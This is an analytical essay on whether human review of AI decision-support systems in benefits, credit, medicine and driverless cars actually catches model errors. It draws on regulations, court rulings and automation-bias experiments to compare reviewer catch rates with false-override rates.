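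All of these uses must meet the same minimum practices. Agencies must test the system before deployment, even if a person will review its output. They must also assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm. People affected by a decision must have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

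However, the words "principal basis" make the requirements depend partly on how much the output influences the decision. An agency can use AI within a high-impact programme and still conclude that the output is not a principal basis for the decision. If the use is on the presumed list, an official must document that conclusion and notify the agency's chief AI officer. Elsewhere, the memorandum treats AI as a source of risk even when it "merely informs" a decision. A fraud score that caseworkers treat as one item among ten therefore poses a recognised risk but may not trigger the memorandum's minimum practices.

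The memorandum also excludes AI used in national security systems, and its definition of AI leaves out software that follows only rules written by people. That definition would probably exclude HMRC's matching of benefit claims against travel records, although a family whose payments stop has the same problem whether people wrote the rule or a model learned it.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices, and they were supposed to stop any high-impact use that did not comply. It is hard for outsiders to tell how many met the deadline, because the memorandum requires agencies to publish summaries of waivers and of decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, but not the test results or impact assessments that would show compliance.

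Agencies were unevenly prepared three weeks before the deadline. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, found that the Department of Homeland Security had central governance structures and a detailed inventory of its AI uses, while a small agency that supervises offenders was still developing its procedures. The Department of Labor had an impact assessment framework but apparently had not published the assessment. Langevin also cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules. This record gives little reason to assume full compliance, though missing paperwork does not prove that an agency's models were unsafe.

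An agency can also lawfully avoid some requirements. Its chief AI officer may waive a required practice if following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions, such as letting participants opt out where possible. A pilot can still harm people, but its limited size keeps a shared error from reaching everyone.

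Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, ties requirements more closely to how long an effect lasts and whether the government can undo it than to how autonomous the system is. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, including systems with fixed rules.

| Level | Typical effect of the decision | Final decision |
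|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | The system may decide |
| II | Moderate impact, probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide |
| III | High impact, difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person must decide |
| IV | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | A person must decide |

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a human decision-maker when a system's effects are serious. It also adds other duties, such as expert review, and does not relax them because a person is present. Departments answer a questionnaire that produces an impact score, and a department that earns at least 80% of the available points for mitigation can deduct 15% from that score.

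Reversibility is less objective than the table suggests, because the level depends on which effects officials consider. An agency can repay a suspended benefit in full, which might suggest Level II, but a family that lost its home in the meantime has suffered a Level III or IV effect.

Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm that a wrong decision could do. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An independent body must assess software in class IIa or above before it is sold.

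The FDA and the EU can therefore treat the same software very differently. In the United States, the antibiotic program could reach doctors without any premarket review. In the EU, it would normally be at least class IIa, since a doctor uses its output to choose a treatment. The treatment differs because the FDA's exemption relies on the doctor to examine the recommendation, while the EU's Rule 11 is based on the possibility that the resulting decision is wrong.

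Even under Rule 11, regulators consider the software's role in a decision as well as its effect on the patient. A table in guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group classifies software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the information the software provides. For a critical condition, software that diagnoses or treats is in class III, software that drives clinical management is in IIb, and software that only informs management is in IIa.

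It is hard to set requirements without considering a system's role in the decision. If effect on people were the only test, a spell-checker would be high-risk whenever a judge used it to write a sentencing decision. Influence is a better measure of that role than autonomy, which depends on who signs the decision. A judge signs whether they use a spell-checker or a risk score, but the risk score may greatly influence the length of the prison sentence, while the spell-checker has almost no influence on it.

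### Grading the whole decision process

M-25-21 applies to the functions of a system that use AI, and Rule 11 applies to a software product. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this scope is too narrow to support claims about safety. AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy. For a fraud model, it is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

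Kroll and colleagues regard safety as an emergent property, one that arises from the interactions between a system's parts and can't be determined by examining each part separately. A high AUC, a good result on a fairness benchmark and resistance to distorted inputs are properties of the model. The researchers argue that these are necessary but do not establish that using the model is safe. In the imaginary agency, if caseworkers catch 50% of the wrong scores instead of 80%, wrong decisions more than double while the model's AUC stays the same.

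One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker aircraft. It worked differently in the passenger jet, in ways Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. A hospital that buys a risk model because it worked well elsewhere is reasoning similarly, but its nurses may have less time, or its doctors may use the score for a different purpose.

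Kroll and colleagues also question the purpose of the person between a system's output and its effect on people. They note that if a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug combination, the hospital may blame the nurse for failing to catch it, even though the nurse had neither the time nor the information to do so. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide after the Uber crash. A reviewer can therefore make an institution look safer without reducing errors, because the errors appear to be the reviewer's.

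Kroll and colleagues base this criticism mainly on disasters, which show how safeguards can fail but not how often they do. Thousands of reviewers may be catching errors every day in cases that nobody investigates. A company that sells the same model to 50 agencies would also have difficulty grading the whole process, because it cannot inspect every office.

Car makers have a partial answer to that second difficulty. ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a component without knowing which car will use it, provided the supplier states its assumptions and the car maker confirms them. A model vendor could similarly state that its error rate is acceptable only if caseworkers have ten minutes for each file and access to independent records. The agency would then have to show that its caseworkers have both, which HMRC could not have done for its full rollout.

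### Predictions too weak to act on

A more radical objection is that some decision-support models should not exist, however robust they are. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan make this case in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They examine systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and base a decision about that person on the prediction. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they selected eight consequential systems, tested seven criticisms against each, and found that all seven applied to every system.

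Some of the criticisms concern faults that better engineering might reduce, such as a mismatch between the training data and the people the model is used on. Others concern problems that better engineering would not reduce. The outcome in the data may differ from the one the institution cares about, as when the data record arrests rather than crimes. An accurate prediction may not show which action would help. Many social outcomes are also hard to predict because they depend so much on events that have not happened yet.

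The best-known evidence for that last claim comes from a contest that Salganik and colleagues described in 2020. They gave 160 research teams data on several thousand American families, with almost 13,000 variables collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best models explained only about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent losing a job. These models did little better than a simple model with four variables.

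A weak prediction does the most damage when the outcome is rare. Suppose 5% of the imaginary agency's 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 70% of the fraudulent claims and 30% of the honest ones. It flags 3,500 fraudulent claims and 28,500 honest ones, so 89% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. This can happen even if the data feeds work perfectly and every score is what the model's designers intended. In dependability terms, the fault is the decision to use such a weak prediction, and backups and monitoring programs can't remove it.

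Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such systems, rather than critics having to prove harm. One objection is that people also predict badly. Without a model, someone still has to make the decision, and an official working from experience may do worse.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides strong evidence for this reply. The researchers studied about 758,000 cases in New York City between 2008 and 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release a defendant before trial. The judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charges and criminal record.

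Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers could not directly compare the model's errors with the judges'. They relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although all see broadly similar defendants. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known, and used the model to choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They then compared the results.

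Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. In the researchers' simulations, following the model could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

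The numbers are large enough to rule out a general assumption that unaided judgement is safer. However, a missed court date is an imperfect measure of flight, since it includes both parents who could not find childcare and people who left the state. The results also come from a simulation using old cases. New York changed its bail law in 2020, so a court using that model afterwards would have faced a distribution shift.

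Preventing missed court appearances is a different task from predicting them, whether a judge or a model makes the prediction, and it may also be the better option. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) redesigned New York's summons form and sent text-message reminders, which reduced missed appearances by 13% to 21%. Their study involved low-level offences, so these percentages are not directly comparable with those of Kleinberg and colleagues.

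The comparison with human decisions deserves more weight when an institution cannot avoid making predictions. A bail judge must either release or detain the defendant, and both choices involve a guess about the future. If a model predicts more accurately than the judge, refusing to use it also harms people. A benefits agency looking for fraud can instead check documents, select claims at random or investigate specific evidence, so beating a caseworker's hunches does not alone justify using a model.

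The bail results are also hard to reconcile with the argument for lighter requirements. The simulated gains appear when the model's ranking determines who goes to jail. If judges always follow the ranking, they will catch none of its errors, and if they often override it, they will lose some of those gains unless they mainly override it in cases the model got wrong. To claim both the model's accuracy and the protection of a judge's review, a court would need evidence that its judges can tell which recommendations to reject.

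## How much a model decides when a person makes the final decision

The argument for lighter requirements assumes that a person decides whether to act on a model's output. This is nearly always formally true of decision-support models. It was true of HMRC's scheme, in which staff made each suspension manually and thousands of eligible families still lost their Child Benefit. Whether the person protects anyone depends on how much the model influences their decision, and a model with no autonomy can still have a strong influence.

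### Measuring influence

A simple measure of a model's influence is the share of final decisions that would change if its output were reversed. Suppose a model marks each benefit claim "pay" or "refuse" before a caseworker decides it. If every mark were switched and the rest of each file stayed the same, a caseworker who ignores the model would change 0% of the decisions, and one who always follows it would change 100%.

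Counting how often staff agree with a model is easier than measuring how much it influences them, but agreement can be high without any influence. If a caseworker and a model are each right 95% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, they will agree on about 90% of yes-or-no claims even if the caseworker never looks at the model's output.

An agency could estimate the model's influence on decisions by giving 200 closed files to pairs of caseworkers. One member of each pair sees the model's original output and the other sees the opposite output. If the pairs disagree on 130 files, the raw estimate is 65%. Some pairs would have disagreed anyway, so the agency also needs pairs in which both members see the same output. If those pairs disagree on 10% of files, the model's influence is roughly 55%.

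Influence is related to coverage, the share *c* of wrong outputs that caseworkers catch. Reversing a correct output makes it wrong, so if the decision changes too, the caseworker would have missed that error. If caseworkers decide correctly when the output is correct, influence is about 1 − *c*. For example, if they catch 80% of wrong outputs, the model's influence is about 20%. The test probably overstates how many of the model's own errors caseworkers catch, because a randomly reversed output is often obviously wrong, while the model's own errors tend to fall on claims that are hard to judge.

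M-25-21's "principal basis" test is also about influence, but the memorandum gives agencies no way to measure it.

### Four stages of automation

Scales of autonomy usually grade how closely a person has to supervise a machine. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) uses one that resembles the car industry's. At "conditional autonomy", the operator can look away but must be ready to step in on request. Such a scale suits a vehicle that someone may have to take over, but a credit score would be near the bottom of it even if the lender always followed the score.

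Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four stages and grade the automation of each one separately, from fully manual to fully automatic:

- **Information acquisition** is gathering the data, such as a claimant's payroll and travel records.
- **Information analysis** is working out what the data mean, such as the probability that the claim is wrong.
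- **Decision selection** is choosing what to do, such as suspending the payment.
- **Action implementation** is doing it, such as entering the suspension in the payment system.

"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes ten levels of automation for the decision stage. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At successively higher levels, it narrows the options, suggests one, or acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. At the highest level, it decides everything and ignores the person.

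| System | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled robot | Partly automatic | Manual | Manual | Automatic |
| Benefit-scoring model | Automatic | Automatic | Caseworker | Caseworker |
| Driverless car | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

The benefit-scoring model automates much of the analysis but little of the action. A caseworker who receives only a score and a short summary may be free to decide differently, but has little information to support a different decision. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and they propose judging a design partly by its effects on workload, complacency and skill. For example, a caseworker who used to read the whole file may stop once it comes with a score.

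The four stages show where a model could influence a decision, but not how much it does. Two banks could buy the same credit score and have the same grades at every stage, even though staff at one bank follow the score and staff at the other investigate each applicant themselves.

### A credit score that the lender nearly always follows

The EU's highest court considered the first kind of bank in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about them. The applicant asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that the lenders made the decisions.

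The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) lists the article's three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. SCHUFA's computers produced the scores automatically, but it was less clear whether a score counted as a decision. A bank employee had made the final refusal, according to a case note, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*.

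In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that when SCHUFA produced a credit score, that was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Court relied on the German court's finding that lenders refused almost all applicants with insufficient scores. It also wanted to avoid a gap in protection, because if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, an employee's involvement could take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The applicant would then have no right under that part of the law to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

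The judges thus rejected SCHUFA's argument that any harm came from lenders' independent decisions, as the National Law Review notes. The law firm Bristows writes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The prohibition has exceptions, including explicit consent and necessity for a contract. According to Michalsons, another law firm, the judges left the German court to decide whether a national exemption covered SCHUFA.

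The reversal test gives a more exact idea of what "draws strongly" might mean. Suppose a bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. If the same 100 people had high scores, the bank would lend to 70 and refuse the other 30 for different reasons, such as too little income. Assuming the two successful applicants are among the 70, reversing the score changes 68 decisions. The scores' influence is therefore 68%, even though the bank follows low scores 98% of the time. That is still a large influence, and I would be surprised if a court called it weak.

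However, the judges set no threshold and took the German court's description of lending practice as given. A lender might try to escape the ruling by adding a second factor to its procedure, and only measuring that factor's influence would show whether it ever changed a decision.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a woman was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated credit assessment had used her data. A telephone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because of the assessment. The Court suggested that the explanation could include how far different data would have changed the result, which is a reversal test applied to the model's inputs.

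In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on contractual necessity even when a person could have made the decision. That would widen an exception but would not change how the SCHUFA judgment defines a decision. The UK, which the judgment does not bind, replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, the test is whether a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

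### A model that chooses which files staff open

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses Targeted Case Reviews to check whether people receive the right amount of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. A review can find overpayment, underpayment or possible fraud, according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*.

In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select Universal Credit cases for review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). By November 2026 DWP was testing an AI model to help select them, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department said staff would make all the decisions.

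A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and how the results differed by characteristics such as sex and age. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it did not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no figures. This is consistent with the test, because a Targeted Case Review checks accuracy and is not a fraud investigation. But a review can uncover suspected fraud, so a model that selects claims for review can still affect who is investigated.

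Staff can correct the model's mistakes only in the files they open. Suppose the imaginary agency stops reading every file and lets a model choose 10,000 of its 100,000 claims for review. The agency has 10,000 incorrect claims, but the model picks only 2,000 of them. The staff review the selected claims flawlessly, correcting those 2,000 and confirming that the other 8,000 are fine. Another 8,000 incorrect claims remain among the 90,000 that nobody opens. The model has made 8,000 false alarms and 8,000 misses. The staff catch all the false alarms but none of the misses, and better training would not change that.

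The 20% success rate in this example matches DWP's actual rate for 2024–25, before the AI test. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, a National Audit Office summary, reports that 20% of the claims reviewed that year were incorrect, while DWP had expected 24%.

The model's influence here depends on which decision is measured. In every case, reversing the model's selection changes whether staff open the file, so its influence on that decision is 100%. Reversing the selection changes the amount paid in only 10,000 cases, so its influence on payments is 10%. Those cases are the 2,000 that staff would no longer correct and the 8,000 that they now would, if they had time to open them. An agency that measured only the effect on payments would conclude that the model had little influence, even though it determined which claims staff reviewed.

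Not being selected for review can harm claimants who receive too little, because a review could reveal the mistake. DWP estimates that claimants across all its benefits received £4.9 billion less than they were eligible for in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). If designers train a selection model mainly to find overpayments, it may rarely select these underpaid claimants. Claimants who unknowingly receive too much can also suffer if they are not reviewed, because the debt they may have to repay keeps growing.

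Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that DWP says it tells people when it may have made an automated decision about them and how to ask for a human review. This notice is of little use to claimants whom a selection model has passed over, because as far as they can tell, nothing has happened. DWP also estimates overpayments by sampling claims, including some that no model would have picked, but a national estimate does not correct an individual's payment.

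Being selected also affects people before a caseworker decides anything. DWP already uses a separate model to flag risky requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans that support new claimants until their first payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's fairness assessment, reports that the department made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 and also considers how long flagged applicants wait. That wait can harm someone who has no money for food, even if the caseworker then approves the request.

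### A driverless car that waits for an answer

Autonomous machines also rely on people. When the software in a Waymo driverless taxi has low confidence in its reading of a scene, such as a lane that may be closed, it can request help from a remote worker. The worker looks at the camera images and answers, while the software continues to steer and brake. For that one choice, the software works much like a decision-support model.

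A remote worker's answer can matter a great deal. In January 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco ran a red light after a remote worker gave it a wrong instruction, and a moped rider approaching the junction fell. During the city's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. The cars normally treat these as four-way stops, but some requested confirmation first. Waymo later said that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

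Remote assistance does not reduce a driverless car's need for robust software, because the remote worker sees only the scenes that prompt a request. If the software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, it sends no request and the car drives on. Similarly, when a model selects which claims people review, the reviewers do not see the claims it wrongly passes over.

A rule based strictly on autonomy would also give odd results here. The car would count as autonomous for most of a journey but as a decision-support system for the few seconds in which a worker confirmed a manoeuvre, even though its passengers face much the same danger throughout.

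### When the model deserves its influence

Defenders of these models can reply that high influence is sometimes good, because reviewers should usually follow a model that is more accurate than they are. DWP told Parliament in July 2025 that its advances model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. That comparison does not show how the model would perform against experienced caseworkers choosing for themselves, but the bail study in New York found large potential gains over judges.

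Overruling an accurate model can easily add errors. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of 10,000 yes-or-no claims, and a caseworker deciding alone would be wrong on 15%. Following the model every time produces 500 wrong decisions instead of 1,500. If the caseworker overrules the model on 300 claims and is right on 60% of them, this corrects 180 mistakes and adds 120, for a total of 440. If the caseworker is right on only 30%, the total rises to 620. Overruling reduces errors only when the caseworker is right on more than half of the overruled claims, which requires being fairly good at spotting the model's rare mistakes.

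So there are good reasons to let staff follow an accurate model, but as with the bail judges, doing so gives up most of the protection their review provides. Review allows a model's error rate to rise by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *c*), which is roughly 1 ÷ influence. At an influence of 95%, this factor is only about 1.05, so the model needs to be almost as reliable as one that makes the decisions itself.

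The model also has to stay accurate enough to justify its influence. If a broken data feed raises its error rate from 5% to 40%, caseworkers who have learned to follow it will make 4,000 wrong decisions in 10,000 claims, instead of the 1,500 they would have made without the model. Their trust was reasonable until the feed broke, and they have no obvious reason to withdraw it unless something alerts them to the fault.

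## Do human reviewers catch the model's errors?

The imaginary agency's caseworkers catch a fraction *c* of the wrong scores (the catch rate) and override a fraction *f* of the right ones (the false-override rate). Their review helps only if it removes more wrong decisions than it adds.

Suppose that 5% of the agency's 100,000 scores are wrong, and that caseworkers catch 60% of the wrong scores but also overrule 2% of the right ones. They miss 2,000 wrong scores and overrule 1,900 right ones, so 3,900 people receive a wrong decision, compared with 5,000 without review. Reading all 100,000 files therefore cuts wrong decisions by only 22%. If caseworkers overruled more than about 3.2% of the right scores, review would cause more wrong decisions than it prevented.

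A more accurate model makes the reviewers' job harder, because it gives them fewer errors to catch and more right scores to spoil.

| Scores that are wrong | Catch rate | False-override rate | Wrong decisions without review | Wrong decisions with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 5,000 | 3,900 |
| 5% | 60% | 4% | 5,000 | 5,800 |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 1,000 | 2,380 |
| 1% | 20% | 2% | 1,000 | 2,780 |

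The last row is plausible because people check less when a machine is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people showed more automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

These totals count every wrong decision equally. An agency might reasonably accept some extra overpayments to avoid cutting off eligible families, in which case it should count the two kinds of mistake separately.

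### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers often struggle to tell which outputs were wrong in real casework, so they plant errors and observe how people respond. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half the doctors received the original recommendations, and the rest received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

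Doctors given ChatGPT's original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice altered to contain errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the gap on the other cases was probably about 28 points. Nobody had told the doctors to follow ChatGPT, and only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

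*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal but did not solve the problem, which is a reason to worry when an agency gives its checks to temporary staff, as HMRC did.

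These numbers can exaggerate how much the advice itself misleads people, because a case that is hard for the model may also be hard for the doctor. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared consultations in which doctors could see the software's suggestions with others in which it ran hidden in the background. Doctors who could see the suggestions made a first diagnosis that matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who could not see them still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Whether or not the advice caused the mistake, the patient still has the wrong diagnosis and the catch rate is still low.

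Hiring experiments test whether people catch a different kind of error, a preference for one group over another. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people simulated AI recommendations while they chose between equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations. The University of Washington (2025) reported that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates without AI or with neutral AI. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants' choices shifted toward that race, and they followed biased recommendations as much as 90% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Some were influenced even by advice they rated as poor.

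Professionals did not do clearly better in a larger European experiment. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant performed well. One group had no AI, another had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

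The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, and review can filter out discriminatory advice only if people reject it more often than fair advice. They did not follow the models blindly. According to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues, they took the advice in 55% of cases, close to the 50% expected from choosing between two applicants at random. They also overrode the fair model in ways that suited their own preferences.

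Rejecting good advice can be just as harmful as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down, killing all 290 people on board.

### People and models together

Someone who catches few errors may still decide better with a model than without one, but the main evidence up to 2023 on whether the person improves on the model alone was discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed more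 promise. According to MIT Sloan, combinations also tended to succeed when people alone were better than the AI alone. This is consistent with the two reviewer rates, since people who are good at the task can tell which outputs to reject.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of large language models, but later trials have found a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two such trials by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, doctors who used GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer, and they did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

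In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer and supporting sources from CORA, a system that searches medical literature, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The study's counts give the two reviewer rates. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors' final answer was right in 31 of those, so *c* was 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, and the doctors' final answer was wrong in 67 of those, so *f* was 10%. In total, the doctors gave 128 wrong final answers, compared with the 92 they would have given if they had copied CORA every time.

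Part of the reason is that the questions CORA got wrong were also harder for the doctors. Working alone, the doctors correctly answered 73% of the questions CORA got right but only 52% of those it got wrong. The argument for lighter requirements depends on people and models making different mistakes, but here their mistakes overlapped.

Doctors were more likely to give up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one when they thought a source it displayed supported that answer. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors who thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source did support it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the doctors who found a source convincing may have been less sure of themselves to start with. Still, the result raises doubts about rules such as the FDA's,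 which exempt some software partly because it shows doctors the basis for its recommendations.

### Where review has worked better

Many laboratory experiments give people little reason to check the model's output carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies, nine of which found automation bias. Five of the nine hired online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three of the nine used experts on tasks that matched their work and found much weaker effects. All four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

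A trial with pathologists supports that view. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 readings met the researchers' definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. This is far better than the radiologists' results in Dratsch's experiment, although the catch rate may be below 90% because some of the pathologists may have been wrong with or without AI. The pathologists could examine the tissue themselves, so they had better evidence than the model's answer.

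Recruiters using a model in practice have also improved on its recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured how fairly shortlists treated men and women, with higher scores meaning fairer treatment. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699, and the score was 0.791 after recruiters chose among them. Recruiters who ignored the AI and searched manually did slightly better, at 0.813.

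The strongest positive evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI estimated the risk of cancer, sent higher-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

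| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The procedure with AI therefore found more cancers without more false alarms, and it reduced the radiologists' workload. The evidence on cancers found between screenings is less conclusive. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just inside the 20% limit the researchers had set for concluding that AI was no worse.

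The Swedish radiologists read every scan themselves rather than approving the AI's verdicts, and the AI decided only which scans needed a second reader. If it gave a woman with cancer a low score, one radiologist still read her scan, whereas a benefit claim that a selection model passes over may get no human attention at all. The arrangement also saves a lot of work. If the AI sends one scan in ten to two radiologists, 1,000 scans require 1,100 readings instead of 2,000.

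The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how often the AI misled a radiologist. It does measure how well the whole decision process performs compared with the one it would replace, which is what matters most to patients. A benefits agency could copy this design by having a caseworker decide every claim and a model select which claims a second caseworker also decides. This would cost more than having one person glance at a score, but every claim would still get at least one full human judgement.

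### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence does not support. As a result, the policies lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial tools. Officials feel safe adopting a tool because someone will check its output, and when it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

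This could happen at the imaginary agency. Suppose its old procedure produces 3,000 wrong decisions a year. The model alone would produce 5,000, so managers would reject it. But if they assume that caseworkers will catch 80% of the wrong scores and never overrule a right one, they expect only 1,000 wrong decisions and adopt the model. The caseworkers actually catch 60% of the wrong scores and overrule 2% of the right ones, which leaves 3,900 wrong decisions. That is 1,100 fewer than the model alone would produce, but claimants are worse off than under the old procedure, which the agency would have kept without the promise of review.

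That argument is weaker where an agency would use the model anyway, because imperfect review is then better than none, as long as reviewers remove more errors than they add. Green's first claim also seems too broad after the Swedish trial, which found that people and AI could work well together when the arrangement was carefully designed and tested.

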